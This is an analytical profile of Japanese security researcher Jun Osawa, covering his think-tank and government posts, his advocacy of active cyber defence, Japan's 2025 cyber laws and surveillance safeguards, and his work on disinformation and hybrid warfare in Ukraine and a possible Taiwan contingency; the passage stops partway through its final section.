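# Jun Osawa: career and work on cyber security and information warfare

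## Education, research posts and government service

Jun Osawa (大澤淳, born 1971) is a Japanese security researcher who works on cyber security and information warfare. He has been based at the Nakasone Peace Institute (NPI), a Tokyo think tank, for most of the time since 1995. He has also served in the Foreign Ministry and in the National Security Secretariat, the Cabinet Secretariat office that coordinates Japan's security policy. Osawa has argued in print for changes in how Japan defends its networks, sometimes in the same years that he held posts in the offices that make such policy.

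Cyber security usually means protecting computers, networks and data against theft, damage and disruption. Osawa specialises in the part that concerns states. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF), a private foundation where he is a senior fellow, lists his field in its Japanese profile as サイバー安全保障, using the word for national security rather than the English loanword that an IT department would use. *古典的リアリズムの世界に回帰するサイバー空間* (Osawa, 2018), an essay on the return of great-power rivalry to cyberspace, describes early on an attack against Estonia. On 27 April 2007, tens of thousands of computers, hijacked without their owners' knowledge, began to flood the servers of the country's government, parliament, news media and banks. In this type of attack, known as a DDoS attack, so many requests arrive from so many machines that the server stops working.

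The word "cyberattack" covers a wide range of incidents. In *サイバー攻撃と複合的脅威*, an NPI paper on the term's meaning, Yamamoto (2026) applies it to both a pro-Russian hacker group's DDoS campaign against Japan in October 2024 and the 2025 ransomware attacks on the companies Asahi and Askul, which halted business and may have leaked data. Yamamoto warns that such a convenient label can cause needless alarm.

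Disinformation is false or misleading material spread to deceive. Information warfare is a state's wider use of information, true or false, to weaken or steer an opponent. Cognitive warfare is information warfare that aims at how people perceive and judge, so that they act as the attacker wishes. *認知戦における「修正ナラティブ」と政府信頼性* (Ushiwaka, 2026), a paper from the Defence Ministry's research institute, gives an example from the days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Intruders put a message on official Ukrainian websites warning readers that their personal data was now public and that they should fear the worst. They used a technical break-in to target readers' state of mind. Osawa classes such combinations as hybrid warfare, which *新国家安保戦略とサイバー、情報戦への対応* (Osawa, 2024) describes as using cyberattacks and information warfare before tanks and missiles.

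### The four institutions

The NPI is named after Yasuhiro Nakasone, prime minister from 1982 to 1987. It was called the Institute for International Policy Studies (IIPS) when Osawa joined, and older documents use that name. The institute is close to the political establishment. In 2022 its chairman was Taro Aso, a former prime minister, and its president was Ichiro Fujisaki, a former ambassador to Washington, according to the press notice *当研究所の上席研究員に廣瀬陽子氏が就任* (2022).

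SPF is larger and more varied, with programmes ranging from Japan–US security to ocean policy and scholarships. It calls itself an independent policy research organisation in its profile *Tsuneo "Nabe" Watanabe*.

The Secretariat, by contrast, is part of the government. It opened in January 2014 to support the National Security Council, where the prime minister and a group of ministers discuss foreign and defence policy.

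The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) is a public agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Koyama (2025), a member of the agency's Security Center, describes its job in the slides *情報セキュリティ10大脅威とその対策* as supporting national IT strategy with technology and skilled people. The agency took its present form in 2004, though a predecessor dates from 1970. Most of its security work is practical, such as handling software vulnerabilities, responding to targeted attacks and certifying products. But the IPA's brochure also lists analysis of the cyber situation among its tasks, and Osawa's connection with the agency is through this work.

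### Keio, IIPS and the Foreign Ministry

Osawa took a bachelor's degree at Keio University's Faculty of Law in 1994 and a master's in law there in 1996. The faculty also teaches political science, and SPF gives his field as international politics. He became a research fellow at IIPS in 1995. The profile *Jun Osawa* from the ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank, also lists a 2003 lectureship in international studies at Meiji Gakuin University.

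Osawa took his first government post in 2004, spending two years as an analyst in the Second Division of the Intelligence and Analysis Service, the Foreign Ministry's intelligence arm. From 2007 to 2009 he worked in the Policy Planning Division of the ministry's Foreign Policy Bureau. SPF's Japanese profile marks both posts with the term 併任, meaning that he held them alongside another post, his research position at IIPS.

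Osawa's route was not unusual. Junichi Fukuda, who is also now at SPF, worked as a research and analysis specialist in the same intelligence service and as a research fellow at IIPS, according to the foundation's *Junichi Fukuda*. The ministry could draw on the think tank for people who knew a subject, and the researchers saw how officials use analysis. Osawa's early career is best read as an example of this movement between the think tank and government, and is by itself little evidence of personal standing in government.

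IIPS promoted him to senior research fellow in 2009. Nothing in his posts up to then suggests work on computers. Besides cyber security, his profiles still list strategic assessment and the international security of North-East Asia as interests, which fit an intelligence analyst and policy planner. His first recorded cyber work was in 2012, when he joined a study group on cyber warfare and defence at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. In 2013 he was a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, where he published an essay on cyber defence. He also held a visiting post until 2016 at the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies (GRIPS), a Tokyo graduate school that trains many officials.

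In 2013–14 Osawa sat on a Cabinet Office advisory panel outside the cyber field. The panel advised on "communication concerning territorial integrity", meaning how Japan should present its territorial claims. This is the earliest item in his record that deals with persuading a public, a subject he returned to years later when he began working on disinformation.

### Inside the Secretariat

Osawa worked at the Secretariat from 2014, its first year, until 2016. This was the only time he left IIPS, and SPF and the ICDS both list a gap in his tenure there between 2014 and 2017.

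Osawa's English title, "Deputy Cabinet Counsellor", suggests a more senior post than he held. The Japanese title, 参事官補佐, means assistant to a counsellor. A counsellor (参事官) ranks roughly with the director of a division in a ministry. Osawa served below that, at the working level, where officials draft papers and prepare decisions for others to take. SPF's Japanese profile lists his brief as cyber security, which the English version omits.

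Osawa was a specialist some grades below his colleague Jun Nagashima, a senior official, although the titles "Councillor" and "Counsellor" look almost alike in English. Nagashima, an air force officer who later retired as a lieutenant general, became a Cabinet Councillor in August 2013 and Deputy Assistant Chief Cabinet Secretary at the Secretariat in January 2014, according to the ICDS's *Jun Nagashima*.

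Several of Osawa's other titles also differ between the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's Japanese profile of him and its English one, *Jun Osawa*.

| Years | English title | Japanese title | More literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–06 | Analyst, Intelligence and Analysis Service | 専門分析員 | specialist analyst |
| 2007–09 | Policy Planning Researcher and Advisor | 外交政策調査員 | foreign-policy researcher |
| 2009–14, since 2017 | Senior Research Fellow, IIPS/NPI | 主任研究員 | lead researcher |
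| 2014–16 | Deputy Cabinet Counsellor | 参事官補佐 | assistant to a counsellor |
| 2017–19 | Senior Fellow, the Secretariat | シニアフェロー | the English phrase in Japanese script |
| since 2023 | Director, Office of Cyber Domain Awareness, IPA | 情勢研究室長・統括情報分析官 | head of the situation research office and supervising information analyst |
| since April 2024 | Senior Fellow, SPF | 上席フェロー | senior fellow |

The "Advisor" of 2007–09 has no counterpart in the Japanese text. The Japanese version of the IPA title has a second half, "supervising information analyst", that the English omits. The word 情報 in that title can mean either "information" or "intelligence".

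In 2017 Osawa returned to the NPI as a senior research fellow and took up a second post at the Secretariat, this time as a senior fellow. He held both posts until 2019. *Japan Spotlight*, which published his 2018 essay on cyberspace, identified him only as a senior research fellow of the NPI and did not mention his post at the Secretariat, the office that coordinates security policy. The affiliation printed with his work from 2017 to 2019 is therefore an incomplete guide to the posts he held, though there is no sign that the essay expressed anything but his own view.

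Others also moved between the Secretariat and the NPI. Yoko Hirose, a Keio professor who wrote a book on hybrid warfare as Russian strategy, advised the Secretariat from 2018 to 2020 and joined the NPI in 2022.

### Several posts at once

Osawa has accumulated posts since 2018. That year he joined the board of the Kajima Peace Institute, became a visiting research fellow at the Air Staff College, where the Air Self-Defense Force educates its officers, and began part-time work on SPF's cyber projects. The Kajima institute backs policy research. Hosoya's *The EU States and Russia on North Korea Issues* appeared under its name, on a website that also carries Osawa's *Economic Security Challenges and Cyber Security*, a paper on Japan's 2022 economic security bill. However, Osawa's role on the board is oversight, so it is little indication of his own research.

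In 2020–21 the Nakasone Peace Institute (NPI) ran an eleven-member study group on space, cyber and advanced technology. The institute's *「宇宙・サイバーと先端技術」研究会* names Nagashima, who had by then also headed the Air Staff College, as leader and Osawa as one of those responsible for cyber. Osawa gave the group a talk on cyber security in October 2020. Another member was Tomoko Nagasako, then a research fellow at SPF. She and Osawa ran an SPF project on cyber law, disinformation in the Indo-Pacific and active cyber defence, according to the foundation's project outline. She is also a member, now listed under the IPA, of the NPI study group on information warfare that Osawa chairs. Japan has few specialists on these questions, and the same people work together at different institutions, so when an NPI paper and an SPF project agree, the same people may be behind both.

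Osawa has held the IPA post since 2023. He directs an office in the agency's Security Center whose English name, Cyber Domain Awareness, suggests that it monitors what is happening in cyberspace. He took the post four years after his second Secretariat post ended, returning to a public body while keeping his think-tank jobs.

Osawa was an adjunct research fellow at SPF until April 2024 and has been a senior fellow since. The foundation's current cyber project, *Enhancing National Cyber Security Ⅲ*, started in fiscal 2025 and runs for three years, with a first-year budget of 15.2 million yen. Its research fellows are Osawa and Diletta Fabiani. According to SPF's programme page, *サイバー安全保障研究*, the project has two main strands. A study group examines how Japan should organise active cyber defence, which means detecting serious attacks early and disabling the attacker's systems. A public website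 collects cases of disinformation from the Indo-Pacific. SPF also says it wants to move the government to act. In 2025 Osawa testified to parliament on active cyber defence.

Osawa has also written for the Japan Institute of International Affairs. He was in its research group on risks in new domains in fiscal 2023. The institute published Osawa (2024), in *The New National Security Strategy and Responses to Cyber and Information Warfare*, with a note that such reports represent their authors' views. He signed the report as an NPI researcher.

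### Dates in dispute and posts in late 2026

The profiles agree on nearly everything, but this is weak evidence that the details are correct, because the English ones share most of their wording and clearly come from one text. The GRIPS post begins in 2011 in the English profiles and in 2012 in SPF's Japanese profile. The Japanese fiscal year may explain the gap, since an appointment made between January and March 2012 would fall in fiscal 2011, but this is a guess.

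Other conflicts arise because some profiles are out of date. The undated ICDS profile dates from between 2019 and 2023, because it treats the senior fellowship of 2017–19 as over and omits the IPA post. Yet it also describes Osawa as still on the Secretariat's staff. The end date of 2019, which SPF gives in both languages, is the safer reading. Only the ICDS profile lists the Air Staff College, the Keidanren group, the Cabinet Office panel and the Meiji Gakuin lectureship. SPF's analysis site has a second English profile, *Jun Osawa*, which lists articles up to June 2025 but still presents the adjunct post as current, although it ended in April 2024.

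The evidence that Osawa still holds his posts in late 2026 is strongest for SPF, where the cyber project runs until March 2028. The NPI page *Research Project for Risks in the Information Sphere* lists him as chairman and includes a session on foreign influence in upper-house elections, which must mean the July 2025 vote, the only one within the project's three years. The page gives his title as "Senior Fellow", apparently a loose translation of the usual 主任研究員. The evidence for the IPA directorship and the Kajima board seat is SPF's English profile of 1 July 2024. Osawa probably still holds all four posts, though the last two are the least certain.

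## The case for active cyber defence

Osawa made the case for active cyber defence nine years before the Japanese government adopted it. In *Is Cyber War Around the Corner?*, an essay he wrote at the Brookings Institution in 2013, he proposed that Japan and its allies break into attackers' networks instead of only guarding their own. The government adopted the idea in December 2022, and parliament made it law in May 2025. The law gives the state some of what he proposed, with restraints that his essay did not include.

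### The 2013 essay

Osawa began by conceding that nobody had yet died in a cyberattack and that a purely digital conflict would not meet the usual scholarly definition of war, which requires at least 1,000 battle deaths. He worried instead about cyberattacks on power, transport and banking that accompany a physical attack or cut officials off from the networks they need in a crisis.

He argued that such attacks tend to follow international disputes. The 2007 attack on Estonia arose from a dispute with Russia over moving a Soviet-era monument. A second wave on 10 May used nearly a million computers abroad and halted online banking and cash machines at the country's two largest banks. In South Korea, malware shut down the internal networks of broadcasters and three major banks on 20 March 2013, five weeks after North Korea's third nuclear test. South Korean investigators blamed North Korea.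 A ruling-party legislator said the government estimated the damage from this attack and another in June at US$800 million or more.

The pattern rests on four cases (the others are Georgia in 2008 and South Korea in 2009), and Osawa did not count the disputes that passed without an attack. The Korean case also fits the pattern less well than it first appears to. By his account the North spent eight months preparing, starting well before the nuclear test, so the test can explain the timing of the attack but not the preparation. The long preparation does support the next step in his argument, because an attacker who needs eight months may leave traces for a defender to find.

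Osawa argued that defensive measures alone cannot keep attackers out. He said allies should warn each other quickly and "invade attackers' networks in return", both to see what the enemy is doing and to strike back. He called this "collective cyber defense". He proposed it for the US–Japan alliance, whose foreign and defence ministers had just met in Tokyo and put cyberspace on the agenda for new defence guidelines. Japan's special contribution would be secure technology for control systems, the computers that run power stations and factories.

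Striking first requires detecting an attack in advance, and for this Osawa called global surveillance like that of the US National Security Agency (NSA) "absolutely imperative". According to news reports he cited, Tokyo had turned down an NSA request in 2011 to help tap fibre-optic cables across the Asia-Pacific. Article 21 of Japan's constitution forbids the government to violate the secrecy of communications. Osawa countered with Article 12, under which citizens should use their freedoms for the public welfare, and concluded that Tokyo should reconsider. This is the weakest step in the essay, because Article 12 places a duty on citizens and he did not explain how it would authorise the state to monitor their traffic.

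He also saw the danger in what he was recommending. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden had shown that the NSA spied on allies, including Japan, partly for economic advantage. Osawa warned that betraying a friend destroys trust and makes collective defence against real enemies very hard. He wanted "better judgment" on the scope of surveillance, but didn't propose a rule or a body to enforce it.

### From proposals to national strategy

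In October 2018 SPF published a proposal whose title calls for Japan to create a cyber security agency. Osawa joined the foundation's cyber work that year, so he may well have contributed to it. But on its programme page, SPF credits the proposal to a project on strengthening defence in cyberspace and names no authors, so it is safer to attribute it to the foundation.

Osawa's next argument was about theft. In the 2022 economic security paper, he wrote that Chinese attackers were targeting six of the ten industries Beijing had marked for development in its "Made in China 2025" plan. He cited a 2021 case in which Tokyo police referred a Chinese Communist Party member to prosecutors over a rented server in Japan that had been used in attacks on some 200 defence and aerospace companies and research institutes.

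The paper also defined active cyber defence more broadly than hacking back. Under its definition, a government identifies the attacker and then uses diplomatic pressure, prosecution, sanctions and counter-attacks to discourage further operations. Osawa complained that the economic security bill of that year contained no such measures, and he hoped that lawmakers would add them. Separate laws introduced the powers three years later, using the list of infrastructure operators from the economic security act.

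The National Security Strategy of December 2022 was the turning point. In it, the government aimed to raise Japan's cyber capability to the level of the leading Western countries or above, and promised active cyber defence against serious attacks that fall short of an armed attack. The government would share more information with companies, use telecoms data to find suspicious servers, and gain the power to enter and disable them. A new body would coordinate policy. In his 2024 report for the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Osawa attributed the strategy's urgency to the war in Ukraine.

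The Sasakawa Peace Foundation (SPF) states that its recommendations on information warfare and active cyber defence were included in this strategy, but it cites no official or document in support. The two do overlap, since SPF had asked for a central agency and the strategy promised a central coordinating body. However, the same ideas were available from Washington, London and Canberra, and the strategy used Western practice as its benchmark.

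Osawa then published short policy papers with two Washington think tanks, the Stimson Center and the Wilson Center, in 2023, and in the journal *Asia-Pacific Review* in 2024. Osawa also co-wrote the book *新領域安全保障*, which SPF announced in January 2024. According to its subtitle, it covers the legal problems of cyber operations, space and unmanned weapons.

### The laws of 2025

An expert panel worked out the details between June and November 2024. Osawa is not on the attendance lists for its first or last meeting. He appeared as an expert witness before the Cabinet Committee of the lower house on 28 March 2025. The other witnesses were Katsunari Yoshioka, who had sat on the panel, Masahiro Kurosaki of the National Defense Academy, and Nobushige Takamizawa, also a senior fellow at SPF. By October 2025 Takamizawa was chairing a second government panel, on putting the law into force.

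Osawa described the hearing and the legislation in the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025). The article gives his view of the bill but does not record what he told the committee. It is dated 23 June 2025 but describes the bill as still before the upper house, so he must have written it before parliament enacted the two laws on 16 May.

He sorts the legislation into four pillars. The dates in the table come from *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), a report by Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on cyber threats.

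| Pillar | Main content | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Public–private cooperation | Infrastructure operators register key systems and report attacks; a council shares threat information | 1 October 2026 |
| Use of communications data | The state collects and filters internet traffic that crosses Japan's border | Due by 23 November 2027 |
| Access and neutralisation | Police and the Self-Defense Forces enter attacking servers and disable them | 1 October 2026 |
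| Reorganisation | The prime minister heads a stronger cyber headquarters, with a dedicated minister and a senior official below | 1 July 2025 |

An independent oversight commission, which supervises both the data collection and the operations against servers, opened on 1 April 2026.

Osawa compares the change to a move from siege defence to mobile defence. Japan's older approach relied on firewalls, virus scanners and software patches, much as a defender under siege digs a moat, builds a wall and waits for an attack from an unknown direction. Active cyber defence resembles mobile defence, in which the defender studies the enemy's habits, cuts supply lines and strikes before the assault. The aim is to raise the attacker's costs. Yamaguchi (2025), a researcher at the Defence Ministry's research institute, explains the reasoning in *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価*. Attackers need time, money and skilled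 people to set up an operation, and they often reuse the same servers and methods against several victims. Interrupting them early wastes that investment, and exposing their methods makes those methods less useful elsewhere.

Some of the tactics Osawa lists are mild, such as planting decoy files or feeding an intruder false data. He also suggests that some cases may warrant a DDoS counter-attack to overwhelm the attacker's systems. This makes his idea of active cyber defence broader than the one in Japanese law. Yamaguchi quotes an official telling parliament that the new powers should not cause physical damage or loss of function in the target server, and a DDoS attack is meant to cause loss of function.

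### An intrusion at a power company

Suppose that malware gets into the control system of a large electricity company. The company is probably one of the designated infrastructure operators, which numbered 213 in October 2024, including 44 in electricity. These operators have six months from 1 October 2026 to register with the government the makers and product names of the key systems they already use. Once the company notices the break-in, it has to report it to the minister responsible for its industry and to the prime minister. KDDI Research (2026), in *我が国における能動的サイバー防御法制の動向*, a briefing for companies, notes that an operator who ignores a ministerial order to report faces a fine of up to 2 million yen. That is a trivial sum for a power company, so compliance will depend more on the company's relations with its ministry than on the penalty.

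The next step is to find out where the attack comes from. The company can sign an agreement that lets the government copy its traffic, analyse what comes in from abroad and send back the results. It may decline to sign, but it needs a good reason to refuse to discuss an agreement. If the government suspects a particular foreign server and has no other workable way to analyse the traffic, it can ask the commission for permission to copy the traffic from a telecoms carrier's equipment without consent.

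A computer then sorts the copied data before any official sees it. It keeps technical details related to the suspected attack, such as IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet), times, commands and types of software. It immediately deletes the rest, including email subject lines, email text, attachments and the content of calls.

If the analysis points to a server sending commands to the malware, specially trained police officers can act against it. They may do so only when the need is urgent because serious harm to life, health or property may follow if nobody intervenes. The officers log in remotely, often through the same weakness that the attacker used, check which programs are running, and then delete the malicious ones or lock the attacker out. They need the commission's approval first, except in an emergency, when they notify it afterwards. They must also consult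 the foreign minister if the server is abroad. It usually will be, since the government's explanatory slides on the two laws (2025) report that 99.4 per cent of the attack traffic that police observed in 2024 came from foreign IP addresses. However, attackers commonly route their traffic through other people's hijacked computers, so an address shows only the last machine in the chain.

The Self-Defense Forces respond only to highly organised attacks from abroad. The prime minister can order them to act if a shutdown would gravely endanger the country or its people, if the forces have skills or information the task requires, and if the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, asks or agrees. Even then, they work jointly with the police.

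In late 2026, companies must report and the police may enter servers, but the power for the step in between, collecting communications data, does not yet exist. Recorded Future counts roughly 13 months between the start of the reporting duty and the start of the detection system meant to support it. Until then, the police will have to locate hostile servers from company reports and other intelligence. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge how the powers work in practice, because the authorities do not announce operations, as the software developer Jxck (2026) points out in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*.

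### The secrecy of communications

Osawa sees "no compelling basis" for concluding that the legislation infringes Article 21. He relies on the consent of infrastructure operators, the exclusion of purely domestic traffic, automatic filtering and independent oversight. The lawyer Yuichi Kaido, joint head of a lawyers' group that campaigns against Japan's state secrecy law, reached the opposite conclusion. In *能動的サイバー防御法案を考える* (2025), slides for a meeting with members of parliament, Kaido called the bill constant surveillance of the internet and a cyber version of a pre-emptive strike.

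Consent gives only partial protection, because the power company agrees to share its traffic but a person abroad who writes to the company does not. Jxck notes that the law does not require the agreements to be public, so the sender may never know about them.

The exclusion of domestic traffic is even weaker. According to Kaido, officials told the opposition politician Mizuho Fukushima that some companies cannot separate domestic messages from foreign ones. In that case, the government will accept everything and use the filter to separate them. Under these agreements, the government therefore receives domestic traffic, although the law excludes it from the analysis. Kaido compares this with an October 2024 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court. The court accepted that early detection of foreign cyber threats is an important public interest, but found the German surveillance law partly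 unconstitutional because it lacked adequate rules for domestic data collected incidentally.

The Japanese government replied that the German problem does not arise, because Japan defines foreign traffic by the location of the equipment, not by who is communicating. Kaido answers convincingly that many messages between two people in Japan pass through servers abroad, so a definition based on location counts them as foreign traffic and shrinks the protected category.

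Filtering is the strongest part of Osawa's case. A system that discards the content of messages before anyone reads them is far less intrusive than the NSA programmes that Kaido cites. Kaido objects that the law, unlike Germany's, bans no particular search terms, but this matters less if the system has discarded the content. It is harder to establish whether the filter works as the government promises, and only the commission can check. Its chair and four members take office with the consent of both houses of parliament, inspect how officials handle the data and report to parliament. They have no record of inspections yet because the collection has not started.

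Lawmakers shared some of the concern. Before the lower house passed the bill on 8 April 2025, with the support of three opposition parties, they added a clause on respecting the secrecy of communications and a commitment to review the law later. But at a ministerial press conference in November 2026, quoted by Jxck, the government acknowledged that some members of the ruling parties were calling for purely domestic traffic to be monitored too. If they succeed, one of Osawa's four safeguards will disappear. His own article is inconsistent on this point, since he writes that the strategy will require "real-time surveillance of domestic cyberspace".

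### Entering servers in other countries

Kaido's charge of pre-emptive attack refers to the power to disable servers. He argues that protecting one's own systems well should come first, and that attacking someone else's has uncertain results, may violate another state's sovereignty and could widen a conflict. Supporters of the law have not always helped their case. When operations began, *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (TV Asahi, 2026) quoted a senior administration figure who likened the power to the ability to strike enemy bases.

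Yamaguchi treats the question more carefully. If the measures only remove malware, they probably do not amount to a use of force. Whether they violate sovereignty is harder to settle, because states disagree about what counts as a violation. Germany and Canada hold that an operation with negligible effects does not. The African Union's common position treats any unauthorised access as a violation, however slight the effect, and China takes a similar position on unauthorised entry into networks. Some states could therefore accuse Japan of breaking international law even if it deleted only one file from a server.

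The operation would then need a justification. One is that it was a countermeasure, a normally unlawful act in response to another state's unlawful act. Japan would have to show that a state was responsible, which is difficult when criminals or hijacked machines may be behind the traffic. The government's expert panel preferred a plea of necessity, which does not require another state to have done wrong. But the danger must be grave and imminent, the operation must be the only way to avert it, and the state making the plea must not have contributed substantially to the danger. In the power company's case, a blackout would be grave enough. But the plea would be much weaker if the intruder had come in through a well-known flaw that the company had failed to patch, so the legal case for active defence still depends partly on the ordinary defences of the siege model.

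Yamaguchi recommends plans for different scenarios, tests before each operation and some disclosure afterwards. The FBI took a similar approach when it removed malware that Chinese state-backed hackers had installed on old routers. It first tested its commands on the affected models, then selected only routers inside the United States, obtained a warrant and published what it had done. Japan's police will often act abroad and need no court warrant, so their operations will be harder to justify and will receive less outside scrutiny. The oversight commission will judge whether operations were appropriate, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (2026), but a foreign government has little reason to accept a Japanese body's verdict.

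### What changed between 2013 and 2025

Osawa's core belief remained that fixed defences fail against a determined state and that the defender therefore has to enter the attacker's network. He also continued to rely on American models, drawing on NSA surveillance in 2013 and, in 2025, on "persistent engagement", the US doctrine of constant contact with hostile hackers. By 2025 he also wanted cyber defence to be part of a wider plan covering space, the electromagnetic spectrum and cognitive warfare.

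The legal reasoning changed most. The essay discussed counter-attacks in self-defence and argued that the public welfare could justify limiting the secrecy of communications. The 2025 article describes police powers, prior approval and filters, and accepts secrecy as a limit on the system. This is a much better argument, although the government and its panel designed the safeguards that Osawa's article explains and defends.

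The alliance also became less prominent. Osawa had urged Tokyo to join in American surveillance, whereas the law builds a Japanese system under Japanese control. But this system is close to part of what the NSA reportedly wanted in 2011. The law lets officials collect traffic that only passes through Japan between other countries, and according to government slides that Kaido reproduces, Japan is the hub for nearly all internet traffic across the Pacific. Much of that traffic must belong to people in friendly countries. Osawa's warning about spying on allies would now apply to Japan as well, but he does not repeat it in the 2025 article.

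## From cyberattacks to disinformation and cognitive warfare

Osawa began working on disinformation before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2019 SPF, where he already worked part-time, set up a study group on "cyber fake news". In December 2021 he wrote about hybrid warfare in the magazine *Wedge*. The study group's discussions led to *外国からのディスインフォメーションに備えを!* (Sasakawa Peace Foundation, 2022), a proposal on how Japan should prepare for foreign disinformation, published 17 days before the invasion. The proposal started from Russian interference in the 2016 US presidential election. The war in Ukraine has since become Osawa's most frequent example.

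Osawa continued to study cyberattacks after he took up disinformation. The NPI listed research on both disinformation and active cyber defence in its results for fiscal 2021, and in his later writing Osawa treats disinformation as a reason for active cyber defence.

### The 2022 proposal

Osawa probably helped to draft the proposal, but it is unclear how much of it he wrote. His name comes first in the project's four-person secretariat, ahead of Tomoko Nagasako, but he was not one of the study group's eight members, and the foundation's project page lists Nagasako as the researcher in charge that year. SPF's security research group wrote the text and took responsibility for it, and Osawa credited the group when he cited the proposal later in 2022. It is therefore safer to attribute the recommendations to the foundation.

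The foundation's summary lists five recommendations from the group. It wanted a government centre to monitor and investigate foreign disinformation, and it wanted election systems protected as critical infrastructure. It also called for a code of conduct for online platforms, better media education, and active cyber defence against the people behind disinformation campaigns.

The last idea has an American precedent. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections and for several days afterwards, US Cyber Command cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake social media accounts. Japan's 2025 laws do not authorize such an operation, because they cover only attacks on computer systems.

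Japan has partly acted on the first recommendation. In May 2026 parliament passed a law creating a National Intelligence Council and a National Intelligence Bureau, whose work includes dealing with foreign intelligence activity. But Ushiwaka finds that practical work against cognitive warfare still tends to focus on checking facts after a false story has spread. Ichida (2024), in *Challenges in Measures against Digital Influence Operations*, objects to such measures more fundamentally, arguing that China, Russia and Iran mainly want to widen existing divisions and distrust, and that false stories on large platforms are only one way of doing so. If Ichida is right, a centre that looks for disinformation will miss much of what these states do.

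The proposal also had little evidence from Japan itself. In a comparison of eight jurisdictions, the answer for Japan was "no" on six of seven questions about its defences, the exception being whether it had fact-checking organisations. But SPF's researchers had found no confirmed case of foreign disinformation in the country. They thought the Japanese language had been a barrier, and warned that AI translation was making it easy to overcome. In 2022, the case for action in Japan therefore rested on foreign experience and a forecast about technology.

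SPF's researchers also described how disinformation affects the mind. Language, culture, values and beliefs filter what a person sees and hears. The person compares what gets through with memories, which produces a feeling or an action. A narrative draws on those memories, so a new false claim seems to fit what the person already knows. Russian doctrine has a related idea called "reflexive control", which means steering opponents to a decision that suits Russia while they believe they are choosing freely.

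The proposal calls such campaigns "information-manipulation cyberattacks" (情報操作型サイバー攻撃), a third type alongside attacks that disable systems and attacks that steal information. The name is confusing because SPF's researchers applied it even to campaigns that involve no hacking. The NPI study group that Osawa chairs uses it more narrowly, for disinformation carried out together with cyber operations. In its fiscal 2024 report to the Foreign Ministry, the NPI listed the concept among its new findings, although SPF's group had made it the main theme in 2019. The claim that disinformation and cyberattacks go together can be tested only under the narrower meaning, because it is true by definition if every disinformation campaign counts as a cyberattack.

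### Three stages in Ukraine

Osawa set out his model of hybrid warfare in *Hybrid Warfare in a Taiwan Contingency* (2022) and returned to it in 2024. He also co-wrote a book on the Ukraine war, published in 2023.

In the first stage, long before any fighting, the attacker tries to turn people against their government. Osawa dates this stage in Ukraine to 2014, after the fall of the pro-Russian president Viktor Yanukovych. Russia spread the story that neo-Nazis ran the new government and oppressed the Russian population. Later fakes included a picture of President Volodymyr Zelensky receiving a national football shirt with a swastika on it. Abroad, Russia blamed the war on NATO's eastward expansion.

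The second stage targets the systems a country needs to function. In Ukraine, it came in three waves. In mid-January 2022, attackers launched malware disguised as ransomware and put the "Fear the worst" message on a government website. On 15 February, DDoS attacks hit the foreign and defence ministries and two state-owned banks, whose customers could not use mobile banking or withdraw cash. On 23 February, Microsoft discovered HermeticWiper, a program that destroys a computer's data, in networks including those of the finance, defence and aviation sectors. This wave did little damage because the Ukrainians had taken precautions just beforehand.

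Russia invaded the next day, beginning the third stage, in which cyberattacks on military command networks and satellite links accompanied tanks and artillery. The NPI's slides for fiscal 2023 show the same progression in targets, from citizens' perceptions to infrastructure and then to the armed forces.

In practice, the stages overlapped. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, so the "peacetime" stage ran alongside a war. SPF's 2022 proposal itself lists cyberattacks that shut down Ukrainian power systems in 2015 and 2016, years before the second stage supposedly began. Disinformation continued after the invasion, including a false report that Zelensky had fled Kyiv and a mid-March deepfake in which he appeared to call for surrender. The stages describe when each method became most intense, but they are a poor basis for predicting an invasion, since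 Russia has spread disinformation in Germany and France for years without invading either.

Zelensky quickly answered the first rumour with a smartphone video recorded in Kyiv. In his 2024 report, Osawa wrote that without this reply, morale could have collapsed and Russian forces might easily have taken the city. Nobody can test this claim, and it gives one video much of the credit for a defence that also depended on soldiers.

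### Taiwan and Japan

Osawa offered the Taiwan essay as a "mental exercise". He suggested that the first stage might already have begun, citing mass postings since 2016 supporting candidates friendly to Beijing and opposing their rivals. In his scenario, as a crisis approached, China would try to divide Taiwanese society and hint to other countries that their trade was at risk. Shortly before an attack, it would claim that Taiwan was about to declare independence with American and Japanese encouragement.

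The cyberattacks that followed would be harsher than those in Ukraine, because China would want to avoid repeating Russia's failure to win quickly. Most of Taiwan's communications with the outside world pass through undersea cables that come ashore at four places, three of them near Taipei. Osawa expects China to attack these cables and Taiwan's satellite links first, both physically and electronically. This prediction is the most persuasive part of the scenario because it depends more on geography than on guesses about Chinese intentions. Japan would also come under attack, and China might disrupt Japanese and American power companies, telecoms networks and cloud centres to discourage support for Taiwan.

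The evidence for the first stage is less persuasive. Taiwan's ruling party blamed China for its heavy losses in the 2018 local elections but gave no details of the attacks. In 2020 President Tsai Ing-wen, whom Beijing opposed, won re-election with 57 per cent of the vote, and her party kept the presidency in 2024. China may well have interfered in these elections, but its preferred candidates lost both presidential races.

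Osawa's work on elections has a similar weakness. In February 2024 he published an NPI commentary, *Democratic Elections Under Challenge in Digital Age*, and a report for the Japan Institute of International Affairs. In the report, he argued that Russia looks for an existing conflict in a society, such as immigration, and uses false stories to deepen it, with elections as a prime target. He attributed the fall in African-American turnout between 2012 and 2016 to Russian disinformation, leaks and hacking. But Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot in 2016, so turnout might have fallen anyway. The 2022 proposal was more careful, noting that nobody had yet measured the effect of the Russian leaks on the vote.

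### One operation or two?

Osawa's central claim is that Russia and China run disinformation and cyberattacks as a single operation. In a July 2024 talk, summarised in *China's Information Warfare* (Nakasone Peace Institute, 2024), he pointed out that Japan assigns the two problems to separate authorities although the attackers combine them.

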